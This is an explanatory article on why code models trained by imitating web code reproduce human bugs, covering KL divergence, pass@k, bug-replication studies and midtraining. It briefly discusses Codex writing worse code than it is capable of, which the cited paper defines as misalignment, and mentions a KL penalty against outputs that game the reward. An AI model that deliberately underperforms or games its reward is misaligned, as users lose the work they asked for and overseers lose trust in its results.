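# Why language models trained on web code do not write the code we want, and when training on feedback fixes it

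## What is the gap between the code a model learns from and the code we want?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers build one in stages. In the first and largest stage, *pretraining*, they adjust the model until it gives high probability to the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. CodeLlama, a code model from 2023, gives an idea of the scale: Welleck (2024), in *Foundations*, a lecture from a Carnegie Mellon University course on code generation, lists 2 trillion tokens of mixed web text and code, followed by 500 billion tokens of mostly code. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

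Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is good at generating text that resembles its training data. But people who ask for a program want one that works, and plenty of code on the web doesn't. A model can therefore imitate web code very well and still be a mediocre programmer. This is why developers train the model further after pretraining, partly on feedback about programs it has written itself.

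### How a model learns text and produces it

A model handles text one token at a time. Given a prompt x, say the description of a function, it assigns a probability to each possible first token of the answer. Given that token, it assigns a probability to each possible second one, and so on. The probability of a whole program y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

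Pretraining uses *next-token prediction*: at each position in the collection, it adjusts the model's parameters to give the token that actually comes next a higher probability. A document's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so better predictions at every position raise the log-probability of whole documents. In statistics, this kind of training is called *maximum likelihood*.

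We usually get a program from a model by *sampling*, which means drawing the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the program is complete. A program with probability 0.3 then appears in about three out of ten samples. We can also look for the most probable output. *Inference Algorithms* (Fried, 2024) describes the simplest way to attempt this, greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step and so returns the same program every time.

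Training after pretraining is called *fine-tuning*. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues maximum-likelihood training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for their quality, such as problem descriptions paired with working solutions. In *feedback fine-tuning*, the model generates programs, a *verifier* (a test suite, a compiler, a person or another model) assigns each one a numerical *reward* R(x, y), and an update makes the programs with high rewards more probable. For code, the reward is commonly 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

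### Two distributions

Welleck (2024), in *Learning from [code-related] feedback*, a lecture from the same course, states that the model fits a distribution q, such as code on the web, rather than the desired distribution q′, such as code that passes tests. The *pretraining distribution* q gives the probability of each program occurring in the data, while q′ gives the probabilities that people would like the model's outputs to have. The *model distribution* p is what the model ends up with. Fried (2025), in *Learning from [code-related] feedback*, an updated version of the lecture, keeps this statement and adds low-quality data to the possible reasons, which already included too little data and too small a model.

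This statement covers two shortfalls. The model may fit q badly, so that p differs from q, or it may fit q very well when q is the wrong thing to fit. Welleck raises the second case at the end of the *Foundations* lecture. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Welleck (2025) divides the problem a little differently, into a "task mismatch" (a probable solution is not the same as a correct one) and a "data mismatch" (the data contains unwanted outputs, including buggy code).

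The two 2024 lectures also use q′ for different desired distributions. In one, it is code that passes tests, and in the other, it is code that satisfies a user's intent. Tests are convenient because a computer can run them, but people care about intent, and a program can pass the available tests without doing what the user intended.

A small example makes all this concrete. It comes from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises for beginners, by way of Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. The task is to write a function that sums the three smallest positive numbers in a list. A tempting solution sorts the list and adds up the first three entries, which goes wrong as soon as the list contains a zero or a negative number. In compressed form, the faulty solution and a right one look like this:

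```python
sum(sorted(nums)[:3])                       # forgets the negatives
sum(sorted(n for n in nums if n > 0)[:3])   # right
```

The task description includes one worked example, a list of seven positive numbers. Both versions return 37 on it, so anyone who checked only that example would accept either. On the list −5, 1, 2, 3, the faulty version returns −2 and the correct one returns 6.

Suppose the web contains many attempts at this task, in the following proportions, which are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

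| Kind of program | Share in the web-like data (q) | Share we want (q′) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 100% |
| Forgets to drop the negatives | 40% | 0% |
| Crashes or does something else | 30% | 0% |

A model that fits this q perfectly has p = q, so its samples are right three times in ten. Choosing the most probable output instead may give correct code less often. If each kind consisted of a single program, the most probable output would always be the program that doesn't handle negatives.

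### KL divergence and its two orders

The standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler). For distributions a and b it is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) · log₂( a(y) / b(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: draw outputs from a, note on a logarithmic scale how much more probable each one is under a than under b, and take the average. The result is zero when the two distributions agree. With a logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit.

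KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. If we treat each row of the table as a single outcome, KL(q′‖q) is log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.74 bits, because q′ puts all its probability on right programs and q gives them 30%. The reverse, KL(q‖q′), is infinite because q gives 40% to an outcome that has probability zero under q′.

Training code models involves both orders of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises KL(q‖p), with the data distribution q first. Welleck derives this by splitting the divergence into a part that depends only on q, which training cannot change, and the average of −log p(y) over the data, which next-token prediction lowers. The divergence becomes huge if the model gives almost no probability to a program in the data, whether that program is good or faulty.

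Feedback fine-tuning often uses the divergence with the model first. Developers maximise the reward minus a penalty, β · KL(p‖p₀), where p is the model being trained, p₀ is the model before this training, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Welleck presents the penalty as a guard against useless outputs that earn a high reward. This order suits feedback training because it lets the model give up faulty programs completely. In the toy case, moving the model entirely onto right programs gives a divergence of 1.74 bits from the base model, which the extra reward can outweigh. With the base model first, the divergence would be infinite, and no reward could outweigh it. Even with the model first, the divergence grows when the model moves onto something that the base model hardly ever produced. Putting all the probability on a program that had one chance in a million gives a divergence of about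 20 bits.

### Counting successes with pass@k

KL divergence needs probabilities that nobody can write down for real code. What people can do is sample programs and run them. If a single sample solves a task with probability p (a plain number here, the model's total probability on right programs), the chance that at least one of k independent samples solves it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the toy case p is 0.3, so pass@1 is 30%, pass@5 is 83% and pass@10 is 97%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its tasks.

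The classic figures come from Codex, which OpenAI trained on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call this training fine-tuning because they started from a general language model, but it was next-token prediction on lightly filtered code, so Codex counts here as an imitator of web code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, reached a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%.

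The distance between those two numbers is informative, and so is the fact that it isn't larger. If every problem had a success chance of 28.8%, a hundred samples would be practically certain to solve all of them. So the chances must be very uneven. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which single samples succeed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, a hundred samples still fail about six times in ten. (They also made the sampling more random for large k, which blurs the comparison a bit but doesn't change the picture.)

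Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k by drawing n = 200 samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the 200 include at least one correct program, and on average it equals the true pass@k. Measuring the success rate p on a limited number of samples and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler, but gives estimates that are too low on average.

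A high pass@k is useful only if you can tell which sample is correct. A variant of Codex trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. Generating a hundred samples per problem and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised that to 44.5%. Using the tests to choose raised it to 77.5%. The model's probabilities therefore help identify correct code, but far less than running the code does.

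Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution, often with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared word sequences. In the toy case, the faulty program differs from the right one by a single condition, so it would score very well, while a correct program that used a loop and different variable names would score badly. Chen and colleagues checked this on samples from Codex and found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, with the incorrect program often scoring higher.

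Newer models have since replaced Codex, and frontier models score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real issues in real repositories. OpenAI had stopped using that benchmark in February because material from it had increasingly ended up in training data. Scores are lower on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for which practising engineers wrote 100 unpublished changes to large codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit, though the final set favoured tasks that are hard for current models.

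On 80 of those 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. That is a much stricter standard than pass@5, which requires only one success in five. A model that solves a task 70% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.8% but gets all five runs right only 17% of the time. None of these 2026 systems is a base model, so their scores reflect everything developers do after pretraining and are weak evidence of how well a model would do by imitation alone.

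### Unfamiliar prompts and missing ability

The gap between q and q′ is in the answers to a prompt. In the toy case, the prompt could occur word for word a thousand times in the training data, and a perfect imitator would still be right only 30% of the time. People easily confuse this gap with *distribution shift*, where a model meets prompts unlike the ones in its training data. Codex may have had this problem too. Python files on GitHub include configuration files, scripts and stored data, which have little to do with turning a description into a function, and Chen and colleagues suspected that this lowered its scores. They call it a "distribution mismatch", the same phrase that Welleck uses for q and q′.

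Plain lack of ability is harder to separate from other causes of bad code. Chen and colleagues tried to do so by varying what comes before the problem in the prompt. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, to 30 HumanEval problems, then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better on the same problems after correct examples, inability can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the buggy prompts were simply unfamiliar to the model, and thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub has plenty of code with similar bugs. That seems right to the extent that their bugs were typical. They designed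 the bugs to be typical but did not measure whether they were.

There is still no sharp line between "can't" and "usually doesn't". A language model gives nearly every program some tiny probability, so in practice "can't" means the success rate is too low for anyone to find a correct program by sampling. Codex could solve the problem with a success rate of 0.005, and did so about once in 200 attempts. On the competition-level problems in APPS, a harder benchmark, a thousand samples per problem produced a passing solution for only about 3% of the problems.

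## Why does imitating web code well still produce faulty code?

More data and a better fit would not be enough to prevent faulty code. Even with unlimited data, next-token prediction minimizes the average of −log p(y), which is smallest when p = q. In the toy case, a model with p = q is wrong seven times in ten.

Pretraining penalises a model for writing better code than its training data. If we again treat each row of the toy table as a single outcome, the perfect imitator has an average loss of 1.57 bits. A model that is right 80% of the time and splits the other 20% evenly between the two kinds of wrong program has a loss of 2.42 bits on the same data. Its loss is higher mostly because it gives a probability of only 10% to the faulty solution that makes up 40% of the data. If we continued pretraining this model, its accuracy would fall back to 30%.

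As we saw, a model that imitates web code can still write faulty code when it always takes the most probable output. Lowering the *temperature* setting shifts probability towards the more likely outputs, so it is a weaker version of the same approach and has the same drawback.

### Separating a wrong target from an imperfect fit

Real models don't fit q perfectly, so we need a way to tell how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the fit. For any program y that we want,

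q′(y)/p(y) = q′(y)/q(y) × q(y)/p(y).

Taking logarithms and averaging over programs drawn from q′ (the E below stands for that average) gives

E[log(q′/p)] = E[log(q′/q)] + E[log(q/p)].

The left side, KL(q′‖p), measures how far the model is from the code we want. E[log(q′/q)] is the *target term*, which equals KL(q′‖q). It doesn't contain p, so training on the same kind of data can't change it. E[log(q/p)] is the *fit term*, which is zero for a perfect imitator.

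Suppose the desired distribution q′ is q restricted to correct programs and rescaled to sum to 1. In the toy case, q′(y) is q(y)/0.3 for every correct program, so the target term is again 1.74 bits (about 1.2 nats). This holds whether the web contains one correct program for the task or a million, as long as their total probability is 0.3. A stricter standard increases the term. If we also wanted the code to be readable, and programs that were both correct and readable had only 1% of the probability under q, the target term would be 6.6 bits.

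The fit term resembles a KL divergence, but it can be negative because it compares q with p while averaging over q′. The table shows three models, each assumed to spread its probability over the right programs in the same proportions as the data does.

| Model's probability of a right program | Target term (bits) | Fit term (bits) | Total gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.74 | 0.58 | 2.32 |
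| 30% (perfect imitation) | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 50% | 1.74 | −0.74 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row imitates web code poorly but writes better code. This could happen if correct solutions follow a few regular patterns while bugs vary from program to program, so that a model learns the patterns first. Fitting the data more closely would then make its code worse. I know of no reason to think this is usual, and Chen and colleagues found that larger Codex models both predicted held-out code better and passed more tests.

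### Models slip where programmers slipped

Nobody can write down q for real code, but we can look for an effect of a wrong target. A model that imitates people should make the same mistakes they do, in the same places. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes an overlap between generated bugs and common human errors. A more precise test uses places in real projects where a programmer wrote a bug and someone later fixed it. Researchers give the model the code up to that point and compare what it writes next with the buggy and fixed versions.

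*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Codex would reproduce bugs or their fixes when completing code from Java projects. The test used 16,899 bugs, each confined to a single statement. The largest Codex model available to the researchers reproduced the original bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. The other 10,180 completions matched neither, and most of those the researchers checked by hand were wrong. Codex gave completions that matched the bug about the same probability per token as completions that matched the fix, so its probabilities were little help in telling them apart.

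Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on seven models, from the small CodeGen-350M to GPT-4o. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of documented defects in open-source Java projects, and looked at the first line each model wrote. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched the fix or came closer to it than to the bug, and 149 that matched the bug or came closer to it than to the fix. They report that 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, though their counts for the seven models add up to 415 out of 1,043, or 39.8%. The share was 82.61% for GPT-4o and 15% for Gemma-7B.

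The lines that exactly match a bug or a fix are the most reliable part of this evidence. Guo and colleagues couldn't run single lines of code, so they sorted the rest by textual similarity, but a line can differ from a fix by one character and still be wrong. Ten volunteers agreed with the sorting in 84% of the cases they judged. GPT-4o's exact copies were split almost evenly between bugs (152) and fixes (151).

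Some of this copying probably comes from memorising the particular projects. ConDefects is a collection of faults from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. On it, only about 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines were identical to the original bug, but buggy and correct lines were still about equally common. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in more than age, but it suggests that models can make the same mistakes as people without having memorised them.

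These numbers come only from places where a programmer went wrong, so they don't show that models write bugs half or two-thirds of the time in general. Jesse and colleagues cite an estimate that the kind of bug they study occurs about once in 1,600 lines, so the correct version is far more common at an ordinary line. To see how much this selection matters, suppose programmers have a 2% chance of writing a certain bug in half of all places and a 40% chance in the other half. Of the places where the bug occurred, 95% would be in the riskier half. A perfect imitator would write the bug 21% of the time overall, but 38% of the time in the places where programmers had written it.

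The same selection biases comparisons with people. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) covers 153 cases where programmers had written vulnerable code. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, repeated the vulnerability in 33.3% of them and produced the fix in 25.5%. Copilot's lower failure rate doesn't show that it writes safer code than people, because the study included only cases where people had failed.

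### What the models had seen

If bugs in the training data cause bugs in the output, it should matter whether that data contained the bug or the fix. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) looked for both versions of the same 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes in the Stack v2, a huge public code collection used to train the models they tested. They searched it with an index of short text fingerprints and found neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14%, and only the bug for 7%.

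So the fixes were better represented than the bugs, but when Al-Kaswan and colleagues sampled five completions for each pair, the models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix. This was true in all four groups, including the one where the search found neither version. When the training data contained only the bug, the models produced the bug even more often. When it contained only the fix, the StarCoder2 models produced the fix slightly more often, but the rate hardly changed for SmolLM3, a small model trained on a mix of code and other text.

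This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that a model repeats whichever version it saw more often, though it fits imitation in general better. A model learns how programmers continue a given piece of code from much more than verbatim copies of one statement, and in every place sampled, a programmer had written the bug. A model that had learned programmers' habits well would tend to write bugs there even if it had never seen the project. Missing context could also explain the bugs. The models saw only the preceding part of the file, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that this may not be enough to determine which version is right. In that case, even a very good programmer would sometimes write the bug.

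Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the bug and of the fix in each pair. In 68% to 79% of the pairs, depending on the model and on what it had seen, the fix's least probable token was more probable than the bug's. They conclude that the model in some sense "knows" that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

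I think this conclusion relies too heavily on the probability of one token. How often a model writes a piece of code depends on the product of all its token probabilities. Suppose a three-token bug has probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and a three-token fix has 0.4 for each token. The fix has the higher minimum, but the model writes the bug almost four times as often (24% against 6%). Measures that use all the tokens gave a weaker and less stable preference. The fix had lower perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, in 62% of the pairs when StarCoder2-7B's training data contained only the fix, and in 44% when it contained only the bug.

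Even so, perplexity favoured the fix in 57% of the pairs where the model had seen neither version, and the model still generated more bugs there. Length may explain part of this, because fixes tended to be longer, and a longer statement is less likely to be generated word for word at the same average probability per token. It is also hard to say what the minimum measures, since for StarCoder2-7B it favoured the fix more often when the model had seen only the bug (78%) than when it had seen only the fix (68%).

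The effect of having seen the bug or the fix also depends on the kind of bug. When the bug was a wrong operator, the models favoured the fix whichever version they had seen. When it was a wrong number, Mellum-4B (a code model from JetBrains) favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31 if it had seen the fix, but favoured the bug in 102 pairs and the fix in 56 if it had seen the bug. These counts compare the geometric mean of the token probabilities for each version.

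In this study, the StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved almost alike, as we would expect if the main problem were the training target. But this doesn't hold for all models. Using the same pairs, Jesse and colleagues found that the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 in the smallest CodeGen model to 1.30 in the largest.

None of these studies shows how much of a model's faulty code comes from faulty training data. That would require training otherwise identical models on data with and without the bugs. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and Cai (2026) reviewed 114 papers on how training data relates to defects in generated code. They treat data quality as one of several contributors, along with model architecture, prompting and how developers sample from the model. They say it is still an open problem to trace defects to each contributor in controlled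 experiments.

### Codex and the definition of misalignment

The Codex experiment with buggy prompts comes closer to a controlled test, because it holds the model and the problems fixed and changes only the preceding code. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, as an imitator should. On the web, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more buggy code, so continuing with bugs is the better prediction. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse in some respect, classifies the result as "unwanted imitation".

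Larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did, but the drop from their results after clean examples was also larger. A larger model makes more use of the evidence in its prompt, and in this case the buggy examples suggested that the programmer was careless.

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on the 158 problems with no examples in the prompt. It still did clearly worse than it did after correct examples, so it was writing worse code than it was capable of. I find this more telling than the result with buggy examples, because an ordinary user's prompt has no planted bugs.

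They used the experiment to define *misalignment* in a measurable way. By their definition, a model is capable of a task if prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or a similar technique can get it to do the task. It is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of producing A and of telling when the user wants A and when the user wants B. A model that can't produce A is merely incompetent. Misalignment corresponds loosely to the target term in the split above, and incompetence to the fit term.

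Codex clearly meets the first condition, because it can write better code. It is less certain that it meets the second. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise an instruction to write correct code, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Imitating web code should also produce insecure code, since the web is full of it. When asked to set up encryption keys, Codex models of various sizes often chose clearly insecure settings, and larger models were not consistently better across a tenfold range of sizes.

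### Is it enough to ask for correct code?

One objection is that we don't have to sample from the whole of q. If good and bad code occur in different contexts, a prompt that resembles the context of good code should produce good code without further training. Chen and colleagues' correct examples worked this way.

For a perfect imitator, we can work out how much a cue in the prompt helps. By Bayes' rule,

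odds of right code given the cue = odds without the cue × (how often the cue accompanies right code ÷ how often it accompanies wrong code).

In the toy case, the odds of a right program are 3 to 7 without a cue. If authors write "correct solution" above right programs one and a half times as often as above wrong ones, the cue raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, and the success rate goes from 30% to 39%. Reaching 90% would take a cue that is 21 times as common above right programs as above wrong ones. General claims of quality can't be nearly that informative, because people who publish faulty code mostly believe it works. The instruction in the Codex experiment, "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs", is probably too rare on GitHub to be informative at all.

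The comment "ignore negative numbers" would nearly eliminate the faulty solution, because hardly anyone writes that above a program that keeps the negatives. But to write the comment, the user must already have noticed the trap, which is the hard part.

Jesse and colleagues' experiments with prompts fit this picture fairly well. They inserted various comments before the place of the bug and counted how often the largest Codex model then wrote the bug and the fix:

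| Added to the prompt | Bugs | Fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Description generated from the buggy code | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| Hint that there is a bug here | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| The bug and its fix | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |
| Description generated from the fixed code | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |

The description generated from the fixed code more than doubled the number of fixes, but it also revealed part of the answer, because the model that wrote it had seen the fixed line. Descriptions generated from the buggy code also helped Codex, perhaps because commented code is better on average, but they worsened the ratio of fixes to bugs for all the CodeGen and PolyCoder models. No prompt, including the one that contained the fix, made fixes more common than bugs.

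Picking the best of several samples has a similar limit when the choice relies only on the model's own output. Guo and colleagues tried choosing the completion most similar to the others, asking a language model to choose, and training a separate model to do it. Even when they pooled completions from all seven models, the chosen lines were still split about evenly between correct and buggy, with an average of 51% correct for the similarity vote. A vote picks the most common answer, which is often the buggy one in places where programmers tend to make mistakes.

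Context can also do harm when almost all of it is correct. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, flipped one operator (a plus into a minus, say), and had models complete the function from a point after the change. CodeGen-2B succeeded 54.9% of the time from the unaltered beginning, 3.1% from the altered one, and 9.3% without any partial solution. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the model could only add to the code, not correct it. But a sensible programmer would have worked around the flipped operator more often, or at least done no worse than without a partial solution. In 90% of the cases, the main failure was that the model wrote the usual completion as if nothing had changed.

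Unlike Codex, which adapted to the bugs in the code it was given, CodeGen mostly ignored the bug. A system that predicts likely text can understandably fail in either way, even when the user wants correct code. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) reports a similar problem in four current models. When asked to adapt existing code to a new setting, they often overlooked the bugs that the new setting created and copied them into their output.

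Users also choose less and less of the context themselves. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's current Codex (a different system from the 2021 model) search a repository and load files from it into the prompt. They do this partly to match the project's style, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines the risk that they also copy its security flaws.

To give the model a better cue, Chen and colleagues suggested labeling the pretraining data by quality and putting the "high quality" label in the prompt when people use the model. A label that reliably accompanied correct code and nothing else would meet the condition in Bayes' rule, and a perfect imitator given that label would write correct code. But a person or program would first have to work out which code is correct.

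## How do scarce data, narrow data and a small model widen the gap?

A model that imitated web code perfectly would still reproduce its bugs, and real models imitate it imperfectly. They learn from a limited sample, the sample leaves out much of what people ask for, and a model of limited size can't represent everything in it. Collecting more files of the same kinds adds examples of patterns that were too rare in a smaller sample, but it doesn't add the kinds of code that are missing. A larger model fits its data better, but even a perfect fit would only make it match q.

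### Patterns too rare for the sample

Suppose one in a thousand programs that read a text file deals properly with some unusual encoding, and the training data contains 500 programs that read text files. The chance that none of the 500 deals with the encoding is

(1 − 1/1000)^500 ≈ 0.61.

Without other information, maximum likelihood gives each pattern a weight equal to its share of the sample. With probability 0.61, the sample doesn't contain this pattern and the model gives it no weight. With probability 0.30, the pattern appears exactly once and gets a weight of 0.2%, twice its true share. With probability 0.09, it gets even more. The weight is correct on average over many samples, but no single sample of 500 can produce the correct value.

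A neural network uses the same parameters for many kinds of program instead of keeping separate counts like this, so it may have learned the encoding from code that writes files and give the missing pattern a sensible probability. The calculation is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. But when the network has nothing to generalise from, the pattern's probability will be close to zero. Feedback can't easily fix that, because a verifier can only reward programs that the model sometimes writes.

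A small sample can miss rare bugs as easily as rare good habits. Scarce data hurts mainly because code that handles an edge case correctly is often rare, while the common solution ignores the edge case.

More data solves this for any given pattern. With 5,000 programs instead of 500, the chance of missing the encoding falls to 0.7%. But a pattern that occurs once in ten thousand programs still has a 61% chance of being missing, so ten times the data moves the problem to patterns ten times as rare. This hardly matters for beginners' exercises, but it matters a lot for a library with a few hundred users, and there may be no more data to collect. Codex had already trained on hundreds of millions of lines, which Chen and colleagues call a significant fraction of the public Python code on GitHub.

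### Kinds of code that the web lacks

If a pattern never occurs in the source, a sample of any size will miss it. Web code almost never pairs a written task with its solution, and it records how someone arrived at a solution even less often.

The overall mix of training data can matter more than a large difference in model size. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with GPT-Neo, an open model trained on general text that included 8% GitHub code. With one sample per problem, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters solved 6.4% of the HumanEval problems, while a Codex model with 85 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size, solved 8.2%.

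Codex had a milder version of the same problem, since much of its training data had little to do with the standalone functions that HumanEval tests. To add more relevant data, Chen and colleagues collected about 50,000 problems with known solutions. About 10,000 came from websites for programming contests and interview practice. For the other 40,000, they ran the automated tests of open-source projects and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function called, which gave them working functions with tests. They then had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded the ones it never solved, judging them either ambiguous or too hard. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the remaining problems produced Codex-S.

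Averaged over model sizes, Codex-S beat the corresponding Codex model by 6.5 percentage points at pass@1 and by 15.1 points at pass@100. It reached a given score with ten to a hundred times fewer parameters than Codex. The extra training used less than 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Codex itself. The larger gain at pass@100 suggests that, on some problems, the new examples raised the chance of a correct program from almost zero to a level detectable in a hundred samples, rather than only making the model settle on its best answer more often.

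Chen and colleagues' new training examples matched the task better than ordinary functions on GitHub, and they were also correct, which ordinary functions may not be. Part of the gain may therefore come from correctness rather than the better match. To separate the two effects, they would have had to train another model on the same number of functions of the same kind without checking them for correctness.

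### Finished code and the work behind it

Coding agents have widened the mismatch. An agent searches a repository, opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, but the repository mostly preserves the result. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes an attempt to add this process to the training data.

The researchers built 68.6 billion tokens of text from millions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Each example gives the description of the problem, then the full contents of the files that the change touched, then the edits in the order the programmer made them. A language model added summaries and rewrote uninformative notes such as "fix". The examples resemble work sessions, but they never show the programmer opening the wrong file, because the researchers took the list of relevant files from the finished change. They also contain no test results.

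To supply those, the researchers had an existing model, GLM-4.6, work on tasks in executable copies of real repositories and recorded everything it did and everything the computer returned. This produced 3.1 billion tokens. About 18,500 runs passed all their tests and 55,500 did not. The researchers also kept the failed runs because they still contain error messages and the model's attempts to deal with them.

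They then continued next-token prediction on this material, starting from two Qwen2.5 base models. Developers call such a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning *midtraining*. After supervised fine-tuning on the successful runs, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.1% of SWE-bench Verified and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 58.5%. These scores are far below those of the best current systems, so the useful comparison is with the same models without midtraining.

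Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at NVIDIA in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They used a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, whose pretraining data contained almost no interactions between an agent and a computer. They trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of pull requests, whole repositories, edit histories and build logs, once with agent runs making up about a tenth of the mix and once without them. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified in percent. Models in the same row received identical fine-tuning afterwards.

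| Starting model | No midtraining | Midtraining without agent runs | Midtraining with agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 53.0 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |

The Nemotron row is the clearest evidence that the kind of data matters more here than the amount, because both midtraining runs used 100 billion tokens. Training on ordinary software data added 0.8 points, and including agent runs in the mix added another 3.0. Singhal and colleagues trained each version only once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, which could easily account for the 0.8-point gain.

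For the larger Qwen model, most of the gain came from the pull requests instead. But in a further test in *daVinci-Dev*, midtraining on 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests alone left both models' scores where they had been without midtraining (52.9% and 56.5%). Only the full set of pull requests, which also covered other programming languages, raised the scores. It isn't obvious why a benchmark of Python projects should need the other languages, and the gains may be too small to justify looking for a reason.

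The size of the gain also depends heavily on the fine-tuning that follows. Midtraining on pull requests raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 56.6% to 58.2%, but the gain was larger, from 38.0% to 46.4%, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a much smaller public set of agent runs. Midtraining adds less when fine-tuning supplies good examples of the missing kind.

Singhal and colleagues continued one run on the same mix from 100 to 500 billion tokens. The model's score rose only from 64.1% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but from 57.4% to 62.8% on a version of the benchmark with several programming languages. They didn't test whether the same tokens would have helped as much in longer pretraining or fine-tuning.

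So narrow data can be remedied by adding the missing kind of data, but someone has to produce it. Pretraining data usually contains hardly any records of agents at work, so the researchers built the environments, ran a capable model, GLM-4.6, in them and recorded what it did. Models trained on those records still imitate, because the training raises the probability of whatever GLM-4.6 did, including in the runs that failed.

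### When a model can't tell two prompts apart

Limited capacity does its damage even when every program in the data is right for its prompt. Suppose that a company has two kinds of project. In 60% of them, dates put the month first, and in 40% the day comes first. The only clue is a setting far back in the prompt, and a small model hasn't managed to learn to use it. To this model the two prompts look the same, so it has to give both the same probabilities. Let s be the probability it gives to the month-first program. The chance that a sample is right is

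0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,

and the average loss that next-token prediction tries to lower is

−0.6 × log₂ s − 0.4 × log₂(1 − s).

| Probability of the month-first program (s) | Right answers | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 58% | 1.42 |
| 99% | 59.8% | 2.67 |
| 100% | 60% | infinite |

The loss is lowest at s = 60%, where the model reproduces the proportions in the data and is right 52% of the time. A model that always wrote the more common program would be right 60% of the time, but its loss under maximum likelihood would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to the day-first program, which does occur in the data. Similarly, a model that fits poorly in general tends to spread its probability thinly over everything in the data, because giving each program a little probability avoids a huge loss.

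Training on feedback has no such penalty. The average reward is 0.4 + 0.2s, which keeps rising until s reaches 100%. Feedback therefore raises the average from 52% to 60%, recovering 8 of the 48 points by which the model fell short of 100%. No training can recover the other 40 if the model still can't tell the two prompts apart. To recover them, the developers need a model that can use the clue, or the user has to state the date format where the model can detect it.

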